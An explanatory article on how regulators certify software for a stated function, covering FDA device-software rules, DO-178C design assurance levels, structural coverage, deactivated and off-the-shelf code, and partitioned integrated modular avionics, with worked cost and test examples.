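# General-purpose and narrow validated software in safety-critical certification

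## What does it mean to certify software for a stated function?

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices approve software for a stated function. The maker states the software's purpose, and the regulator reviews evidence that it does that job safely. For example, a physicist at a radiotherapy clinic enters the prescribed dose, the depth of the tumour and the width of the beam into a program whose only function is to calculate how much radiation the machine should deliver. The program runs on an ordinary phone, which also takes photographs, plays music and runs almost any other program its owner installs.

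In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the dose calculator but not the phone. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), software that uses a patient's details to create a dosage plan for radiation therapy is a medical device whatever computer it runs on, while a phone sold for general use is not. The calculator's maker must still test the program together with the platform, and the platform can introduce its own risks. The FDA's example is a radiological image read on a small, low-contrast screen in uncontrolled light.

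The evidence for certifying a narrow product can therefore include a general-purpose one. Aircraft engineers face this with operating systems and shared computers, and device makers now face it with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In each case, the difficulty is deciding how much a component's abilities beyond the stated function should count against it.

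### Verification and validation

Certifying software for a stated function relies mainly on two kinds of evidence, verification and validation. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) defines software verification as confirming, by objective evidence, that the output of each development phase meets that phase's input requirements. It defines validation as establishing that the specifications fit the users' needs and the intended uses, and that the software can consistently fulfil them.

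The dose calculator shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose its requirements include a formula. To verify the program, engineers check that the code computes that formula, that it rejects a negative depth, and that every requirement traces to some piece of design and some test. To validate it, they check whether the formula suits the patients. A formula that treats the body as all water may work well for a tumour in the pelvis but badly for one in the lung, where the beam crosses a good deal of air. A program that implements the formula correctly could therefore pass every verification test and still calculate the wrong dose for lung patients.

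Verification and validation cannot start without a written statement of purpose, because verification needs requirements to compare the code with and validation needs an intended use and group of users. If the maker states that the calculator is for pelvic tumours only, the lung problem falls outside the claim, but the maker then has to consider that clinics may use it for lungs anyway.

John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) similarly distinguishes correct software from perfect software. Correct software meets its written requirements, while perfect software meets the requirements it should have had, and so never suffers a safety failure however long it runs. For example, a fuel system might pump fuel between tanks exactly as specified and still unbalance the aircraft. Rushby adds that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, so certification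 depends heavily on validation.

### Aircraft: failure conditions, probabilities and levels

Aviation authorities certify software only as part of an aircraft or engine, where it performs particular functions such as flight control, navigation or fuel management. The applicant declares the intended function of each system and then analyses how it could fail. Rushby lists three ways: the function can stop, it can work wrongly, or the system can do something nobody intended. The last two are often worse than the first. For example, pilots can take over when an autopilot disconnects with a warning, but they may not notice when it steers gently off course. Unintended function is also the main reason a certification engineer might care about abilities that a product does not need.

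The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions by their effect on the aeroplane and the people in it. The probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The right-hand column gives the matching design assurance level, which sets how much evidence the software needs.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level |
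|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too burdened to do its job reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
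| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

People often quote 10⁻⁹ as a target for the whole aircraft. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the arithmetic behind it is rough. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

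10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby derives the same figure in another way. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. With ten systems per aircraft and ten potentially catastrophic conditions per system, each condition must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour if none is to occur in the life of the fleet.

Both versions depend on the number of things that can go catastrophically wrong. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just inside its limit, would be allowed a total risk three times what the Concorde engineers had in mind. The FAA began attaching numbers to its requirements in 1982 because designers kept adding safety-critical functions, and it did not want the additions to raise the chance of a catastrophe. It has kept the figures because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable,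 and it warns against reading them as accident-rate goals. Besides meeting the numerical limits, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

An engineer can estimate how often a valve or a chip fails from records of others like it. A software fault, however, is a design mistake that is present in every copy from release and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* gives the industry's position that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so aerospace relies on a disciplined process for finding and removing them.

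DO-178C is the guideline that describes this process. The standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show compliance. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that would meet them, and the evidence that shows they have been met. The aircraft's safety analysis assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition the software could lead to, and that level determines which objectives apply. DO-178C does not require the developer to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

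Rushby calls this a conundrum. The tolerated rate of failure falls a hundredfold from Level B to Level A. Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition, the list of objectives grew from 65 to 66, with more of the work at Level A done by people independent of the developers. (Level C had 57 objectives and Level D 28.) Why should slightly more evidence of correctness buy a much lower rate of failure? The best answer he finds, which he credits to earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, treats the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect in the sense above. Perfect software never fails, so

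P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, given not perfect).

If a program had a 1% chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect version failed once in a thousand uses, the estimate would be one failure in 100,000 uses. More scrutiny lowers the chance of imperfection. This explains how the scheme could work, but leaves open how anyone would honestly estimate that chance.

Certified aircraft software has a good safety record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record. Flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to data from one faulty sensor. The main faults lay in the design of the function and the assessment of its hazards, so this was a failure of validation more than of coding. The guidelines' contribution to the good record is also unclear. Rushby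 points to the industry's safety culture, slow pace of change and thorough accident investigations as other explanations. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA go further, arguing that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work at all.

### Medical devices: intended use, classes and clearance

Medical device law uses the term "intended use" for what aviation calls "intended function". Intended use depends more on what the maker claims than on what the product could do. The FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light, which is not a medical device if the maker offers it for general lighting but becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. Labels, advertising and spoken or written statements can all show the maker's intent. An indication is narrower than an intended use because it names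 the condition or group of patients for which the FDA has cleared the device. For example, software for detecting irregular heart rhythms might be indicated only for adults.

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only general controls, which include registration, labelling rules and a quality system. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

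Most Class II devices reach the market by premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the statute. The maker argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. A second dose calculator can therefore cite the first as its predicate. A product with a new use has no predicate and must take another route, and a product whose uses nobody has listed does not fit the comparison.

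The FDA says a device's maker should submit the fuller of two sets of software documents if a flaw in any one of the device's software functions could probably cause death or serious injury. This risk is judged before any protective measures, and the fuller documentation then applies to the whole device.

The FDA also recognises IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, which defines three safety classes. Software is Class A if its failure cannot lead to injury, or if safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable. It is Class B if the injury would not be serious, and Class C if it could be serious or fatal. The order is the reverse of aviation's, where A is the strictest. Like DO-178C, the standard requires more work from developers as the consequences of failure get worse, and it sets no target failure rate. Medical regulation has no counterpart to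 aviation's 10⁻⁹. One may be harder to set because medical devices, from pacemakers to blood-pressure apps, vary far more than passenger aircraft do.

### Three kinds of generality

People call software "general-purpose" for quite different reasons, and arguments about reliability often slide between them.

An operating system is developed without knowledge of the specific products that will use it, such as the dose calculator. The FDA calls this kind of component off-the-shelf software, meaning that it is generally available and the device maker cannot claim complete control over its development. The main gap is that the device maker doesn't know what requirements the developers worked from or what tests they ran. The device maker can still give the finished product as narrow a function as it likes.

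A product with many functions raises another problem, because the functions might interfere with each other. The FDA counts software that analyses data as having one function, and software that stores, transfers and analyses data as having three. Even when the list is long, somebody can write requirements for each function, analyse its hazards and test it. But the number of ways the functions might interfere grows faster than the number of functions, since ten functions make 45 pairs.

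A foundation model that accepts any text or image is general in a deeper sense, because it has no fixed list of tasks. It therefore has no complete set of requirements, and developers cannot verify its output, as the FDA defines verification, until somebody picks a task to compare it with. If a developer builds a product that takes a chest X-ray and returns "refer" or "do not refer", the intended use is narrow even though the model is not. But the same learned parameters serve that task and all the others, and the developer, unlike an avionics engineer with deactivated code, cannot identify the parts the product does not use.

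One object can be general in more than one of these ways. For example, the phone is a product with many functions to its owner and a component of unknown history to the maker of the dose calculator. All three ways involve breadth, meaning the number and variety of things the software can do, whether or not a given product uses them.

### What each side has going for it

The case for narrow software is mostly that evidence of its safety is easier to produce. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests and direct inspection may suffice for simple systems that perform few functions and have few links to other systems. When a system is complex or integrated, nobody can enumerate its states, or the tests would take too long, so the applicant relies on the indirect assurance that DO-178C describes. Narrow software can still be complex internally. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear,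 a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Its software may be complicated, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. An analyst can work through these without understanding every line of code because the function is clearly bounded.

General-purpose software also has advantages. Millions of buyers share its cost, instead of one clinic paying for all of it. Those buyers also use it in ways that no test team would think of, and their complaints get faults fixed. This helps the dose calculator only to the extent that it uses the phone's software in similar ways. Years of video playback, for example, are weak evidence that a routine only the calculator calls will work correctly. But a clinic that commissioned its own operating system to run one program would probably get a worse one than the phone's, and far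 fewer people would find its faults.

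## What does avionics certification require for code an aircraft does not need?

DO-178C allows an aircraft to carry code it does not need, but at Levels A to C the applicant must account for all of it. An operating system with a hundred services therefore costs more to certify than one with twenty, even if the aircraft would use the same twenty services either way. The extra cost comes from the links DO-178C requires between requirements, code and tests.

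### From requirement to code and back

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing the engines' thrust forwards, and they can cause a crash if they deploy in flight. A system requirement might therefore state that they must deploy only on the ground. Developers turn this into high-level software requirements, which describe what the program does, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and finally into source code. At each step they record which requirement each new item came from.

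*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that these records must work in both directions. An engineer can follow them from requirements to code to check that every requirement is implemented, and from code back to requirements to check that every piece of code has a requirement behind it. An unneeded function first shows up in this second check.

A developer who wants to keep the function can write a requirement for it. If that requirement specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements, DO-178C treats it as a derived requirement. The developer must give a reason for it and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Suppose a supplier adds a maintenance mode that lets a mechanic open the thrust reversers in the hangar. No system requirement covers such a mode, so the safety engineers have to consider what would happen if it started in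 flight.

The same kind of record links requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures that run them, and procedures to results. Even robustness tests, which feed the program abnormal inputs, must come from requirements, so a function that no requirement covers has no tests.

### Structural coverage

Engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised, counting only tests based on requirements. Without that rule, a developer could run every unused function once and report full coverage, even though nobody had written down what those functions should do.

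DO-178C uses three measures of coverage, none of which Level D requires. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests have executed every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests have shown that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself.

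Suppose the program deploys the reversers if the pilot has pulled the lever AND there is weight on the left wheels OR the right wheels. These four tests are enough for all three measures:

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Reversers should deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

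Test 1 alone gives statement coverage, because it reaches the instruction that deploys the reversers. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage. MC/DC needs all four tests. The outcome changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in the lever, between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the left wheels, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the right wheels. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

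Suppose the programmer has inverted the signal from the right wheels, so that the program reads "no weight" as "weight". The faulty program passes tests 1 and 2, which together achieve full decision coverage. It fails test 3, in which the pilot pulls the lever with no weight on any wheel, because it would deploy the reversers in flight.

The strict form of MC/DC does not work when a variable appears twice in a decision, because a tester cannot change one occurrence while holding the other fixed. DO-178C therefore also accepts a variant called masking MC/DC, which can handle some of these cases.

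Engineers must also check that the tests exercised the interfaces between components. A compiler or linker can add instructions that don't correspond to any line of source code, so at Level A engineers must look for these instructions and verify them separately.

### Extraneous, dead and deactivated code

Coverage analysis identifies code that the tests never reached, and engineers must explain each piece. Sometimes they missed a case and need another test. Sometimes the code does something necessary that no requirement describes, so they write the requirement and a test for it. DO-178C classifies the remaining code by why it is there.

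| Term | Meaning | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous code | Code left by a mistake, with no requirement behind it, whether or not it can run | An old routine that a team kept after deleting its requirements and tests | Remove it, or show that it is absent from the executable program and that procedures will keep it out of later releases |
| Dead code | Extraneous code that is in the executable program but cannot run in any configuration | A routine whose only caller disappeared in a redesign | Remove it |
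| Deactivated code | Code that is present by design and has a requirement, but is not meant to run in this installation | The driver for a weather radar that the airline did not buy | Keep it, with evidence that it cannot start by accident |

A general-purpose component can go into an aircraft with the code that aircraft does not need classed as deactivated code. The developer must identify this code in the certification plans, design a mechanism that keeps it switched off, and normally develop it in the same way as the rest of the software. Pothon notes that if the code will not run in any configuration of the product, the developer may be able to build it to a lower level or verify it less thoroughly. The radar driver does not qualify for this exception if another airline flies the same software with the radar installed.

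The mechanism matters because unneeded code can do damage when it runs. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, a leftover alignment function caused the guidance computers to shut down.

An unused library function is deactivated code and may stay if it has a documented requirement; otherwise it is extraneous code and must be removed. This is a problem for applicants who buy software, because they often cannot obtain the vendor's requirements and tests.

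### How an off-the-shelf component gets in

Krodel's *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (2001), written for the FAA, surveyed how builders of safety-critical systems dealt with this difficulty. He worked under DO-178B, which had much the same tracing and coverage rules. He found several techniques in use and concluded that hardly any could satisfy the standard alone, so applicants combine them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts alternatives to DO-178C, but its *AMC 20-115D* requires them to ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

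The simplest way to supply the missing evidence is to get the plans, requirements and test results from the vendor. Around 2000, several operating system vendors began preparing such packages for sale. They found reviews the hardest item to supply, because the document originally reviewed often no longer existed. One vendor instead analysed the hazards of its operating system as though it were itself an airborne system. This gave customers a list of hazards to address, but each customer still had to assess its own aircraft system.

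Krodel would let applicants use engineering judgement to fill some gaps if they apply it to a narrow question and write down their reasons. He would not accept it as a general argument that a product is good enough.

Engineers can also reverse engineer the design and requirements from the code. One vendor built a table linking its object code, source code and original header information. Krodel warns that reverse engineering can take as much effort as new development and that the reconstruction may contain errors. Requirements derived from code describe what the code does, including its mistakes. An engineer reconstructing requirements for the faulty reverser program might record the inverted signal as intended, and the code would then pass every test based on that requirement.

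The applicant can restrict a component to some of its functions and use the requirements for those functions as the basis for approval. Build settings, coding rules or run-time checks can enforce the restriction, and the applicant must verify that they do. For example, one operating system vendor let programs reserve memory only at start-up and never release it, which prevented a whole family of failures in flight. Any unused code left on board must be treated as deactivated code.

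**Wrapping.** A wrapper is a layer of purpose-written software between the component and the rest of the system. Krodel describes three designs:

- A porthole wrapper offers a few approved ways to call the component and checks what goes in. It protects the component from misuse but does little to protect the system from the component.
- A shell wrapper encloses the whole component to contain its faults. It requires detailed knowledge of how the component touches everything else, which is usually what the buyer lacks.
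- A worm wrapper protects data on its way through. The system might encode a message before handing it to an untrusted communications package, then check it at the other end.

Partitioning, which keeps a fault in one function from taking memory or processing time from another, gives broader protection of this kind.

An applicant can argue from service history that a component has already worked well in use. Under DO-178C, the argument depends on whether the earlier use resembles the new one, whether there is enough of it, and how carefully problems were recorded. Applicants count flight hours for software that runs continuously, and demands for software that runs on demand, such as landing gear control. The standard sets no minimum, but an applicant who claims more certification credit needs more history.

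The applicant must also consider whether any part of the code was switched off during that period, since a good service record is no evidence for code that never ran. Krodel also objects that vendors' fault databases often mix several versions, that users report failures vaguely, and that vendors have a motive to keep bad news quiet. He thought statistical use of such records would probably suit only software whose failure would have major or less severe effects (Level C and below).

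The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), explains how later projects can reuse certification evidence from an earlier one. The developer first takes the component through certification as part of an aircraft or equipment project. The FAA can then issue a letter accepting the evidence for later use. The developer gives each new customer a data sheet that lists the component's limitations, its known problems, and which DO-178 objectives the evidence meets in full, in part or not at all. The customer has to complete any objectives not fully met and show that the new installation fits the original assumptions.

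The acceptance letter does not certify the component for every aircraft. Krodel had met vendors who told customers "our software is FAA certified" when someone had only used it in a Level D product.

### What the FAA's studies found

Krodel's interviews suggested that the standard kept typical off-the-shelf software out of critical functions but could allow it in less critical ones. At Level A, such products usually lacked MC/DC evidence, and many of the vendors he contacted did not know the term. People independent of the developers also had to satisfy 25 of the 66 objectives at Level A and 15 of the 65 at Level B. He found little evidence that typical products met either level. Level C looked possible with substitute evidence, though even statement coverage could be awkward. Many products could meet Level D.

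One large aircraft manufacturer followed roughly this pattern. It wrote its software in-house, largely because of the demands of Level A, and accepted off-the-shelf products only inside some replaceable units at Levels C and D.

A supplier to the small-aircraft market built a Level D product on Windows NT, Microsoft's general-purpose operating system, and kept it partitioned within a Level C application. The supplier sold more than 200 units over three years without any certification help from Microsoft. It protected its data, used only the functions it considered safe, and stayed on one version of Windows for years. It chose Windows partly because many engineers knew it, but few of them also knew avionics and rigorous software development. The supplier considered desktop products generally poor candidates for aircraft.

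Another company used selected functions of a small real-time operating system called RTXC in a Level D product. The company had only the object code and the user's manual, so it wrote its tests from the manual. As a convenience for other customers, RTXC allowed two tasks to have the same priority. The engineers could not be sure when each of those tasks would run, so they had to avoid the feature by giving every task a different priority.

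In 1999, an FAA notice waived some development objectives for previously developed software at Level D. DO-178C later made purchased software easier to use at that level by dropping the objectives for low-level requirements and source code. An applicant can now use a product whose vendor keeps the source code secret, but still has to show that the product meets its high-level requirements and that any partitioning holds.

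These findings come from a small survey, mostly by telephone, and some of the claims are the vendors' own. Krodel's practical advice depends less on the 2001 market. He recommended a separate plan for selecting, testing and integrating purchased software. He also advised applicants to evaluate each version afresh and to exchange problem reports with the vendor, including faults that customers in other industries find.

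In a follow-up study for the FAA, *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, Krodel (2004) looked at real-time operating systems that host several functions on one processor. Krodel advised applicants to consider whether DO-178B records exist for the system, whether it can meet the safety requirements, and how well it suits the chosen processor. Krodel also said that memory needed fixed limits, including maximum stack sizes. In highly critical systems, the tool that assigns programs to memory locations deserved careful scrutiny.

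The study also found problems that would not show up in tests of the operating system alone. Programs share the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, so one program can delay another by changing the cache's contents. Modern processors also make it hard to calculate a program's longest possible running time. Features added for security might also conflict with safety.

### A worked example

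Suppose an operating system has 100,000 lines of code and a Level A application reaches 20,000 of them. Tests based on the application's requirements can cover at most 20% of the code. The applicant can remove the other 80,000 lines, deactivate them or verify them too.

Suppose, for illustration, that full Level A evidence costs $100 a line, removing an unneeded line and checking the effects costs $10, and the lighter evidence for code that no configuration runs costs $20 a line. Suppose also that a mechanism to keep the unused code switched off costs $300,000.

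| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strip out the rest | 20,000 × $100 + 80,000 × $10 | $2.8 million |
| Deactivate the rest | 20,000 × $100 + 80,000 × $20 + $300,000 | $3.9 million |
| Verify everything | 100,000 × $100 | $10 million |

Stripping out the unneeded code costs less for a single product at these prices. But it creates a private version of the operating system, which weakens any argument from service history. If the vendor issues an important update, the applicant has to repeat much of the work. The operating system's code may also be so interdependent that stripping it costs far more than $10 a line.

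Deactivation keeps the vendor's version intact, but its cost depends on how much of the code stays unused. If a second configuration of the product needed another 30,000 lines, those lines would require full evidence, and the total cost would rise to $6.3 million.

Verifying everything is wasteful for one product, though it may suit a vendor with many customers. Suppose the vendor spends the $10 million once and each customer spends $500,000 on integration. Some work always remains for the customer, who has to check timing and interfaces. The low-level software that connects the operating system to the hardware is also usually specific to each computer. A purpose-built alternative of 20,000 lines, at $150 a line to write and verify, costs $3 million per product. For *n* products, the shared component is cheaper when

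$10 million + $0.5 million × *n* < $3 million × *n*,

which means *n* > 4. The two cost the same at four products, and the shared component wins from the fifth. If integration cost $2 million each time, it would win only from the eleventh.

This calculation assumes that every customer would otherwise build something different. If they all needed the same 20,000 lines, they could share a narrow component for $3 million, which is $7 million less than the broad one, regardless of how many customers used it. A broad component therefore saves money only when customers need different functions. Even then, if ten products together used 60,000 of the broad component's lines, the vendor would still have spent $4 million on code that none of them ran.

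Vendors have an incentive to certify only part of the software they sell to other customers. WindRiver, which makes the operating system VxWorks, told Krodel that its planned avionics package would offer only a subset of the usual interface, with documents to support Level A. Certified operating systems have since become an established choice. *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (Wildes and Gilliland, 2026) recommends them, along with modular designs, to make systems safe and cost-effective.

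The cost of evidence also depends on how much reliability the customer needs. Krodel cites a laboratory experiment for the space shuttle whose builders lowered its reliability target from 99.9% to 97%, since a failure would not endanger the crew. This allowed them to use off-the-shelf components, which they expected to cut their costs by about half.

### Is DO-178C changing in 2026?

The standards bodies are writing a supplement on purchased and open-source software in 2026, but they are not revising DO-178C itself. RTCA works with EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the same standard as ED-12C. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the web page of the working group responsible, lists no new edition of ED-12C. It does list new editions of three companion documents, on tool qualification, model-based development and supporting information, with target dates in 2029 and 2030.

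The supplement will be DO-395 in the United States and ED-337 in Europe. It grew out of requests for more guidance on service history and off-the-shelf software, according to RTCA's *SC 240 TOR Rev 5* (2024). Public comments on a draft closed in March 2025. In June 2026, the FAA (2026) still listed it as work in progress and linked it to a planned new edition of the circular that recognises DO-178C. EUROCAE's page for the subgroup writing it, *WG-117 SG-2*, lists it as a draft targeted for publication in June 2026. The subgroup also plans a further edition and a report on service history for June 2027.

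Levels A and B remain difficult for purchased software. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) records that the software committee asked in December 2025 for advice on a proposed change to the draft concerning purchased software at those levels. A committee member from the avionics maker Garmin asked whether off-the-shelf software could reach a high level of criticality at all. The FAA and EASA representatives replied that they needed more information and that their experts were reviewing the question.

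## How can one aircraft computer run many functions safely?

One aircraft computer can run many functions safely if engineers partition it so that a fault in one function does not spread to the others. One supplier can then develop a general-purpose platform, and other suppliers can add functions to it, providing the evidence that each function's design assurance level requires. By contrast, pilots' tablets run ordinary consumer software and may only do jobs whose failure would have little or no effect on safety.

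### From separate boxes to a shared computer

On older airliners, the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and the flight management system each had its own computer. The computers exchanged data but shared little else, so a fault in one seldom spread to the others. Engineers call this a federated architecture. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) describes its drawbacks. Each computer added weight, used power and needed cooling and maintenance, and most had at least one duplicate in case of failure. A large airliner might carry 50 processors for its major functions, and one faulty processor could ground the plane.

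Running functions on separate computers also caused safety problems. Thrust and pitch affect each other in flight, but the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, and nothing coordinated the two. In turbulence, they could keep upsetting each other's corrections. Designers worked around this by adding modes, and Rushby links the many modes to pilots' confusion about the automation, a factor in numerous fatal crashes. Moving both functions onto one computer doesn't fix this by itself, because engineers still have to redesign the controls.

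Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of an aircraft's separate electronics boxes with a shared platform of processors, memory and system software. The FAA cites the Boeing 777 as an early success, and the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 followed. The platform is general-purpose in the same way as an operating system.

### Memory, time and messages

Each application runs in its own partition. The processor runs applications in a restricted mode, in which a hardware unit checks every memory access against a table. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change that table. If a maintenance logging application attempts to write to flight control's memory, the hardware blocks the write.

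Rushby points out that the memory management units in commodity processors do much more than is needed to keep partitions out of each other's memory. A simple fixed allocation would be enough, and it would be less vulnerable to radiation, which can flip a bit in a chip. A flipped bit in a large, flexible unit could repeatedly send one partition's accesses into another's memory.

To divide up processing time, many aircraft operating systems follow ARINC 653, an industry standard for the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system. Engineers fix a schedule before flight and the computer repeats it continuously. One full cycle is called a major frame. This invented example lasts 40 milliseconds:

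| Time in the frame | Partition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Flight control | A |
| 5–15 ms | Flight management | C |
| 15–20 ms | Unused | |
| 20–25 ms | Flight control | A |
| 25–33 ms | Maintenance log | D |
| 33–40 ms | Unused | |

Suppose a bug sends the maintenance log into an endless loop at 27 ms. A timer interrupts it at 33 ms, and flight control starts on time at 40 ms, when the next frame begins. Without time partitioning, the loop might hold the processor indefinitely.

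The fixed schedule wastes some capacity. Flight management keeps its 10 ms even if it finishes in 4 ms, and 12 ms of every frame go unused. The schedule also adds delay. If flight control reads its sensors only at the start of each window, a reading that arrives just after 0 ms waits until 20 ms, and the response may not be ready until 25 ms. Engineers have to allow for this delay when they design the flight controls.

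Partitions exchange messages only through channels that engineers set up in advance. In a typical design, the kernel copies each message, so neither partition needs access to the other's memory. The receiving function still needs its own checks, because the kernel will deliver a wrong altitude from flight management if it is in the right format.

ARINC 653 also includes health monitoring, which Krodel describes as a set of error codes that the system must detect and handle. The system can respond at the level of a process, a partition or the whole computer. For example, if the maintenance log crashes, the system might restart its partition while the other partitions keep running.

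### Why Level A can share a processor with Level D

Without partitioning, all the software on a computer would need the evidence required for the most critical function, because any of it could make that function fail. Partitioning limits this requirement to the critical function and the software that keeps the partitions apart. According to the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), partitioning software should meet at least the highest level of any software it separates, so a kernel that separates Level A software from Level D software should meet Level A.

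Suppose a flight control program of 20,000 lines shares a computer with a maintenance log of 200,000 lines. If Level A evidence costs $100 a line, as in the earlier example, bringing both programs to Level A costs $22 million. If a 10,000-line kernel separates them, only flight control and the kernel need Level A evidence, which costs $3 million. The log needs only Level D evidence, which at $10 a line costs $2 million, for a total of $5 million.

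The saving depends on keeping the kernel small. Rushby compares two designs. In one, the partitions run on a full operating system and depend on much of its code. In the other, a minimal kernel enforces the partitions, and each partition has its own copy of most operating system services. The second design can still offer applications a wide range of services, but most of them are outside the code that every partition depends on.

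Partitioning can also make it easier to include useful extras, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. Designers have a reason to leave these out if everything on the computer must meet Level A.

Rushby recommends partitions even between two Level A functions. One function might overwrite another's memory without affecting its own operation, so its tests could miss the fault. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is also generally harder than showing that it does its job.

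### Approval in stages

As Rushby noted in *Modular Certification* (2001), aviation authorities then had no established basis for certifying a software component separately from its use in a particular aircraft. DO-297, which RTCA published in 2005, lets applicants build up the evidence for a shared computer in stages. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) accepts it with some changes. It has six tasks:

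| Task | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Platform | The shared resources, partitioning and health monitoring work as documented |
| 2. Application | The application works and stays within the platform's limits |
| 3. Whole system | All the applications fit together on the configured platform |
| 4. Aircraft | The system works once installed |
| 5. Change | The applicant has found and dealt with the effects of any modification |
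| 6. Reuse | Evidence from an earlier project suits the new one |

The platform's supplier cannot list the functions that customers will add, so it specifies a usage domain, which is a complete list of the conditions under which the platform keeps its guaranteed properties. For example, it might allow no more than 16 partitions or no window shorter than 1 ms. Each application's developer checks the application against those conditions. The supplier can therefore verify a general-purpose platform against definite conditions without knowing its final uses.

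DO-297 calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate any requirement already verified for the others. The applicant can then avoid retesting every application whenever one is added. Krodel expects that applicants can similarly limit retesting when an application changes, provided that the change stays inside its partition and does not affect the other partitions' memory or the schedule. A bug fix in the maintenance log could meet those conditions, but giving the log a longer time window would not, because that changes the schedule's major frame.

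One company has to act as integrator and divide the memory and processor time among the suppliers. Its configuration tables are as critical as the code, since a mistyped number could leave flight control too little time to run. EASA therefore assigns configuration data the same assurance level as the software that uses it. It also expects the applicant to disable unused platform functions or show that they cannot interfere, much as DO-178C does for deactivated code.

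The FAA and EASA differ on what a supplier can carry over to the next aircraft. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) provides for letters accepting individual components. EASA says such letters do not fit its legal system. A European applicant can reuse old evidence but remains fully responsible for it, and can claim formal credit only if the platform or application has a separate equipment authorisation.

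### How one partition can still slow another

Rapita Systems points out that the ARINC 653 standard itself warns against assuming that compliance assures robust partitioning. Much depends on the hardware. *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan, 2008) identifies several common features that can break the separation, including interrupts and direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor. Suppose a network card interrupts flight control 40 times in a 5 ms window to signal messages for the maintenance log. If each interruption takes 0.05 ms, flight control loses 2 ms of that window.

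Multicore processors make timing even harder. A single core runs one partition at a time, but partitions on different cores run simultaneously and compete for shared caches, memory and the connections between them. Suppose flight control takes 3 ms on its own. If memory traffic from another core doubles that to 6 ms, flight control can't finish in its 5 ms window, even though every partition has stayed within its own memory and time. A doubling is plausible, as Rushby reported in 1999 that optimisations in memory hardware often made worst-case times twice the average.

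Aircraft makers buy these chips from manufacturers that design them mainly for other markets, such as phones and cars. The aircraft makers usually cannot see the design data. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) states that verifying every possible configuration of such a complex chip is impractical. At Levels A and B, the applicant has to show that the chip's unused functions do not compromise the ones in use.

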